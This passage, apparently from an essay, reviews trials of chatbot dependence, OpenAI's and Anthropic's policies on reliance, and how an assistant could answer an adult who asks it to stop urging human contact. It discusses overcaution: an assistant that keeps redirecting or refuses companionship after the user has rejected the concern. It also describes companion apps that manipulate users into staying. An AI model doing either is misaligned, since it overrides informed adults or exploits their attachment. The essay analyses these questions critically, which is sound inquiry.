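The revised version of October 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, replaces those findings. Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of voice or topic on any of the four outcomes, but they still found consistently worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more, whichever condition they were in. Participants who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent on it.

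The earlier results did not last, possibly because the comparisons held time spent constant even though participants chose how long to talk after researchers assigned them a voice and a topic. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. If that voice led people to talk for longer, holding time constant would hide part of its effect. It would also compare people who talked a lot because the voice was engaging with people who talked a lot to a plain text box, and who may have been lonelier to begin with.

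The revised result does not prove that voice and topic are harmless, because a trial with about 109 people in each condition and a few minutes of use a day could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Why the link with heavy use is hard to interpret

The researchers did not randomly assign how much time people spent with ChatGPT beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have made participants lonelier, or lonely participants may have used ChatGPT more. People who reported more loneliness at the start also had more emotional conversations during the trial, which gives some support to the second explanation. Both could be true, with lonely people using the chatbot more and then seeing less of their friends.

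Every participant used ChatGPT, so the study had no comparison group that went without it. On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks than at the start, and they also socialised less. ChatGPT may have caused either change, but people who join a study when unusually lonely often feel better a month later anyway, and the daily routine of taking part may also have helped.

The trial first measured dependence after a week of use, so its baseline would include any attachment people formed in the first few days, and its results would show only later changes.

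Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, called the trial well designed but argued that its findings did not substantiate claims of harm. They objected to the lack of a suitable control group, the way the researchers modelled usage and the interpretation of effect sizes. They were responding to the first version. The revision supports them on the experimental conditions, because comparisons between these conditions were the only randomised ones and showed no significant differences. The link with heavy use remains, but only as a correlation.

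### Changing how much the chatbot seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), provides stronger evidence about design because the researchers changed the chatbot's behaviour directly. Their study of 3,534 UK adults examined relationship-seeking AI, meaning a model that behaves as if it wanted a bond with the user. It might claim to have feelings or experiences, disclose things about itself and show a personal interest in the user.

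The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internals can be modified. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents the difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies inside the model. As the model wrote, they added a multiple of this vector, *v*, to its internal state, *h*, to give *h* + λ*v*. A positive λ makes the model warmer and more personal, a negative λ makes it colder and more formal, and zero leaves it unchanged. Participants used one of five versions, with λ ranging from −1 to +1. Unlike a written instruction, the vector is hard for users to override through conversation, and researchers can adjust it in small steps. In a preliminary test, 297 people found that the replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

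In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without access to their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, whose ratings fell by roughly 3 points over the month, and the rest came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding ones. Participants found the two types equally helpful throughout.

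Meanwhile, people reported more separation distress, meaning sadness when the week's conversations ended. It averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions and rose faster with them. But it rose in every condition, by nearly 2 points a week, and most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Some of it may have been sadness about the end of the study. Over the same weeks, people came to feel less understood by the chatbot, and this decline was fastest with the relationship-seeking versions. In a good friendship, one would expect attachment and mutual understanding to grow together.

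At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did, making them twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had talked to it only once. Users of relationship-seeking versions were no more likely overall to say goodbye than users of relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also did. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 per cent felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5 per cent for any other version.

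### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually change together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play after they stop enjoying it. The researchers used ratings of engagement and likeability to measure liking and separation distress to measure wanting, then sorted participants by how their liking and wanting changed over the month.

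Liking and wanting the AI both increased for 45.2 per cent of people and both declined for 18.1 per cent. Another 13.8 per cent liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. That share is close to the 25 per cent expected by chance if the two trends were unrelated and each was equally likely to go up or down.

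The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. One additional person developed the pattern for every 23 who used relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding AI, a difference of about four percentage points. Most of the people who showed the pattern would therefore probably have done so with relationship-avoiding AI too. Discussing emotional topics instead of debating policy had a similar effect. Relationship-seeking AI and emotional topics together, the combination closest to how people use companion chatbots, produced one additional case for every 11 people. The statistical test was one-sided, meaning it tested only for an increase, which makes it easier to reach significance than testing for a change in either direction.

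The result shows that a developer's choices can make the pattern more common. These findings are not a diagnosis of dependence, and the researchers did not find that these participants neglected work or friends.

Engagement, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth (a λ of about 0.5) and fell at the highest setting, perhaps because people were put off by an AI that claimed so much feeling. When Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model behaved like their version at 0.28, and newer models tended to score higher. Companies usually train models on people's reactions to short conversations. Relationship-seeking AI had its largest advantage in such conversations in this trial, so companies that train this way probably overestimate how much people will like it later.

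Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes. Over four weeks in adults, the model's behaviour affected attachment far more than its memory did. The New York law and the EU proposal both restrict chatbots' use of what children have told them before. Privacy is a good reason for such limits, but these results weaken the case for them as a way to reduce attachment.

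### Whether people ended up better off

Growing attachment would be less worrying if people were getting something valuable from the relationship. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. Relationship-seeking AI made no discernible difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). The intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average effect in either direction.

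People felt a little better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking version of the AI, though this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This difference doesn't show that emotional conversations did harm, because the people who had them ended up about the same as people who had talked to the AI only once, while the policy debaters ended up better. The researchers suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed an opportunity for something more useful, but they had not randomly assigned people to a month of use or a single conversation.

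In separate experiments, however, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and that the relief continued over a week of use. This can be reconciled with Kirk's results, because someone can feel less lonely after each chat and still have the same number of friends, and the same general level of loneliness, a month later.

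Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included the missing comparison group without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships. Those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater influence on their relationships with family and friends. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small average effect in either direction.

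Evidence on AI use in general is also reassuring, but less relevant, because frequent use could mean writing code or checking recipes. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* used survey data from US adults to imitate a randomised trial. Changes in depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between people who used AI several times a week or more and other people (a difference of −0.18 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.94 to 0.59). Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the original survey took part in the follow-up, and those whose mental health had worsened may have been less likely to return.

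### Why the studies disagree

The findings disagree partly because researchers compared the chatbot with different things. Fang and colleagues compared versions of ChatGPT with one another, so any benefit or harm common to all the versions would not show up as a difference between them. Guingrich and Graziano used word games as the comparison, which are pleasant but not social. A companion chatbot might be better than an evening alone but worse than an evening with friends, and lonely people differ in which of these they would otherwise have.

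The trials also differed in how strongly they changed the chatbot's personality. Fang and colleagues used instructions to make one voice more engaging, while Kirk and colleagues altered the model itself and tested a wide range from cold to warm. Kirk's main trial was also twice as large, and both differences made it better able to detect an effect of personality on attachment. Neither team found that a warmer chatbot changed people's loneliness.

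Kirk's participants were representative of UK adults. A third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants, but only 4 per cent did so daily. OpenAI's platform study suggests that strongly affective use is concentrated in a small group. If harm is also concentrated in a small group, the average effect across the general population could be close to zero even if a few people became much worse off. The average could also be close to zero if a few people benefited a great deal, such as housebound people with nobody else to talk to.

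The trials also gave people a new chatbot for a few weeks, whereas the Replika users who grieved in 2023 had chosen their companions, and some had been with them for years. To study how such a relationship affects someone's life, researchers could ask a random half of willing heavy users to cut down, then compare their sleep, friendships and loneliness with those of the other half. They would have to do it gradually and let people stop, because the effects of an abrupt withdrawal would include the shock of losing the companion as well as any benefit of using it less.

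## Whether an assistant should discourage dependence that the user wants

The trials compare group averages, but a developer also has to decide how an assistant should answer one person, who may have said they like things as they are.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document on how the company's models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version has a section called "Respect real-world ties", which tells the assistant to support the user's connection to the wider world, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion. The assistant may not take part in any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions", or initiate greater closeness, for instance by flirting first.

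Each rule in the document has a level of authority. Users can change rules at the lower levels, so the assistant may swear if someone asks it to talk like a realistic pirate, but no user can waive a rule at the top level. OpenAI writes that it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic. However, it put the rule on real-world ties at the top level, which it mostly uses for dangers such as catastrophic risks and physical harm.

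The sample replies are milder than this ranking suggests. If a user asks whether their romantic feelings for the assistant are okay, the approved answer is yes, provided the feelings don't affect their relationships or make them withdraw from what matters. If a user feels a little lonely tonight, the approved reply offers to talk and doesn't mention other people. The assistant would break the rule if it encouraged someone who is giving up on their friends to rely on it instead.

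Anthropic leaves more to its model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". It accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, and that is fine unless they have said they want to improve. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Neither company's passage on reliance covers a user who has asked the assistant to stop bringing this up.

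### OpenAI's changes of October 2025

On the day it published that version of the Model Spec, OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), one aim was to improve replies to people who showed signs of emotional reliance, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

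OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as did 0.03 per cent of messages. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had put weekly users at 800 million the same month, which would make 0.15 per cent about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that detecting something so rare means accepting some false positives.

| Test of replies to emotionally reliant users | Compared with | Result |
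|---|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT traffic | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |
| Difficult conversations graded by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations graded by software | Previous GPT-5 | 97% of replies acceptable, up from 50% |

All three tests measured whether replies matched the behaviour OpenAI wanted. They can't show whether users later saw more of their friends or felt better. Clinicians graded the same replies, including some about suicide and other mental health problems, and agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even professionals often disagree about what a good answer is.

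In an example from OpenAI, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, explains that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes these conversations easier. Someone who had thought hard about their preference might find the explanation patronising, but they can at least give their reasons in answer to the question.

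### GPT-4o and the plan for erotica

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, the previous default. Users protested, some because they had lost a companion, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The clinicians had found that GPT-4o gave emotionally reliant users more undesired replies than its successor did, so people were fighting to keep the model that did worse by the experts' standard. Perhaps they valued the replies that the clinicians judged undesirable. OpenAI's compromise is hard to defend as protection, because paying for a subscription doesn't make anyone less likely to become dependent.

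OpenAI has also changed course on erotica. Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer it to adults, and told critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). After two delays and objections from staff, advisers and investors, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*). Android Authority reported that the company first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions remained in place.

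### The argument for stepping in

The argument that an assistant should discourage dependence, even when an adult objects, needs four premises:

1. Some reliance harms the user over time.
2. The assistant can tell which reliance is harmful.
3. Stepping in helps.
4. The benefit justifies going against an adult's stated wish.

All four have to hold for the same person.

The evidence reasonably supports the claim that some reliance is harmful, but there is little support for any estimate of how much. The averages in the trials may hide a badly affected minority. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes people who may belong to it. The study used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 2,500 showed signs of severe reliance. In these, people consulted Claude compulsively, and some asked it whether to shower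 or eat first. As in the ChatGPT trial, it is unclear whether the reliance or the difficulties came first.

### What an assistant can see

An assistant knows little about a user's life beyond what the user types. A user who says they talk to nobody else may be recently bereaved, working nights for a month, or exaggerating. Sharma and colleagues also rated each conversation separately and could not track users across conversations.

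Because harmful dependence is rare, even a fairly accurate detector could mostly flag users who don't have it. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are harmfully dependent, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 135 dependent users and about 1,000 others, so only about one in eight of those flagged would be harmfully dependent. These error rates are invented, but a detector would have to be extraordinarily accurate for most of its flags to be correct.

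Friends and doctors also act on partial knowledge, and an assistant can ask questions. The difficulty of detecting dependence is therefore a much stronger objection to refusing someone company than to asking how they are doing. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* argues that companies should already have systems to detect dependency. Such systems could help an assistant decide when to ask, even if they were too inaccurate to justify a stronger intervention.

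### Whether redirection helps

None of the trials tested whether telling dependent users to see other people helps them, but the Claude conversations give some reason to doubt it. In most conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user had some other support with gaps in it, but in about a quarter that support had collapsed, meaning it was absent, estranged or rejected. Advice to call a friend would not help users who have none. Some users avoided other help even though Claude had recommended it, and one description mentions therapy that "never fixed it for six years".

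Discouraging dependence can also feel like rejection. Replika users wrote about their heartbreak when their companions began changing the subject, and a lonely person who hears "you should talk to someone" may reasonably conclude that the assistant is trying to get rid of them.

The best reply to these objections is that redirection can be much better than a stock sentence. An assistant could help someone write to a former colleague, rehearse the conversation and talk about how it went, while still keeping them company. This seems more promising but is untested.

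### Adults' choices and companies' motives

Adults are free to live alone, spend their evenings on video games or stay in one-sided friendships, and few people think a shop or a phone company should talk them out of it. Someone who turns to a chatbot because it is easier company than people is making the same kind of choice. One argument for stepping in is that an assistant, unlike a phone company, takes part in the conversation, and a good friend in that position would say something. But the friend would raise it a few times at most and then have to accept the answer.

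Unlike a friend, a company has a financial interest in people continuing to use its product, which is a reason to doubt it when it defends a user's freedom to keep using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But outsiders can't easily check whether it does this, and OpenAI decides which time is beneficial.

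Companies also have selfish reasons for caution, since a standard referral to a therapist may look good in court whether or not it helps the user. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained to recommend professional help every time, even where this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to prioritize "covering myself" over the person it is talking to. Neither motive proves that a policy is wrong, but both are reasons for independent researchers to measure its effects on users.

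### When the product has shaped the wish

A user's stated wish is weaker evidence of what they want if the chatbot helped produce it. If a chatbot spends months telling a user that nobody else understands them, it has contributed to the user's wish to talk only to it.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) propose "socioaffective alignment" as a response to this problem. In Sharma and colleagues' summary, developers should consider the psychological ecosystem that an assistant and its user create together. An assistant may change the user's preferences while following them, so satisfying those preferences can't be the only measure of whether it serves the user well.

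The study of Claude conversations gives some evidence that users' approval in the moment can mislead. It examined disempowerment, which happens when a conversation makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or leads them to judgements or actions that don't fit their own values. The researchers rarely knew what those values were, so they rated only the potential for disempowerment. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than the average.

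Users gave conversations below-average ratings when there were signs that they had already acted against their values, for instance by sending a relative a message that Claude had drafted. But people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated the conversations favourably, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

This supports discounting momentary approval, but less than it first appears. The fall in ratings is partly circular, because the researchers used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify those cases. People who leave ratings may not be typical users. Sharma and colleagues also treat attachment and reliance as conditions that make disempowerment more likely, so their study doesn't show that people wrongly approve of their own dependence. They warn that an AI risks disempowering people when it substitutes its own value judgements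 for theirs, even with good intentions, and that concern applies as much to overriding a user's wish as to flattering it.

Parents, spouses and advertisers also shape people's wishes, so outside influence alone is not enough reason to discount a wish. One that grew out of months of honest and useful conversation with a chatbot deserves as much weight as any other. A wish deserves less weight if the chatbot produced it by pretending to have feelings or by making the user feel guilty about leaving, as some companion apps did in the audit of farewells. In those cases the company should start by ending the manipulation, which it can do without overruling the user.

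### Who judges endorsement on reflection

Anthropic's test avoids treating all reliance as bad, but it depends on a judgement the user may never have made. If the assistant makes it for them, it has to guess from conversations what they would think under better conditions, and it could easily confuse this with what it thinks is good for them. That would be hard paternalism, even if the assistant described it as the user's own deeper wish.

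The user is the obvious alternative judge, but an imperfect one. A dependent person may sincerely say they have thought it over, just as the users with false beliefs kept approving of the conversations that had encouraged those beliefs. Waiting for the person's later view doesn't fully solve this, since someone who has given up a companion chatbot may have reasons to think badly of it.

Earlier conversations, if an assistant has access to them, could help it judge whether a user would still want the dependence on reflection. They might show that the user had hoped to rejoin a choir and never did, had tried several times to cut down, or approved of relying on the assistant late at night but complained about it during the day. The product's future also matters, because a person who is content to rely on one model may think differently after considering that the company can change or retire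 it, as happened with GPT-4o.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do in human relationships. An assistant could ask at a calm moment whether the user is happy with how much they rely on it, and let them decline to discuss it. This prompts the user to judge for themselves. If the assistant decided for them, it would have no way of finding out whether it was right.

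### Leaving out a feature and refusing a request

Distinguishing the behaviour a company builds in from the behaviour a user asks for resolves much of the disagreement. An assistant that doesn't claim to love users or plead with them to stay isn't overriding the wishes of those who never asked for that. OpenAI's ban on the assistant starting a flirtation is a restraint of this kind.

In August 2026 the company went further for teenagers. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes a version for every user OpenAI can identify as under 18, which leaves out romantic language and implied feelings. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls it an admission that the company could make the adult product less harmful and chooses not to because the harms are profitable. The teenage version shows that these limits are technically possible, but it doesn't show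 that every adult would be better off with them or why OpenAI hasn't applied them to adults.

The distinction is less clear when an adult asks a chatbot to be a romantic partner. The company may see this as declining to offer a service, while the user experiences a refusal. If the company declines for the user's own good, it is acting paternalistically, but the user loses nothing they already had and can still go elsewhere. Taking a companion away from someone who has relied on it for a year interferes with their life much more seriously.

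### An adult asks the assistant to stop

Suppose an adult writes, "You are the only one I talk to. Stop telling me to see people." The user shows no sign of suicidal thoughts or other immediate danger, and the assistant has already suggested seeing people several times.

The assistant could comply and keep talking, which isn't paternalistic and seems compatible with OpenAI's rule. The user can't waive that rule, but it doesn't specify how often the assistant should mention other people. The assistant would still have to avoid encouraging the isolation, so it couldn't, for instance, agree that people always let you down. The risk is that if the reliance is harmful, nobody else may be able to notice.

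The assistant could instead raise the concern once. Since the user has heard the general advice, it should add something they may not have considered, such as that the company could change the model and leave them with nobody to talk to. It could offer to help if they ever want more company, and then stop as asked. This is soft paternalism at most, because it only makes sure that the choice is informed. Askell and colleagues recommend something similar when a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. They say Claude should voice its concern and then do as the user wishes. This is probably the best of the five responses, although it will leave some people relying on the assistant in a way that harms them.

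Once a user has understood the concern and rejected it, repeatedly redirecting them is hard paternalism, because further reminders tell them nothing new. It may also drive them to a companion app that never raises the subject. New facts would give the assistant a fresh reason to ask. For example, if the user mentions a week later that they have stopped going to work, the assistant can ask about that without reopening the old argument.

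Refusing to be the user's companion at all is also hard paternalism if the purpose is to protect an informed adult. It is the most dangerous response for someone with no other support. A company may have other reasons not to offer companionship, but it should make that clear at the start, before anyone comes to depend on the assistant.

The last possibility is that the user set a limit earlier. Suppose they wrote in March, "If I stop seeing people, push me about it, even if I tell you not to," and today they ask the assistant not to. If it pushes anyway, it goes against what they want today, but with permission they gave earlier. Under OpenAI's general rules, a later instruction from the same person replaces an earlier one, so the assistant would follow today's request. That is sensible when people have changed their minds, but it defeats the purpose of a limit set for a moment of weakness.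 The assistant could remind the user of the limit and ask whether they want to cancel it. That is soft paternalism, because it checks that the new choice is considered. If the user calmly cancels the limit and the assistant still enforces it, that is hard paternalism, even though the user wrote the rule.
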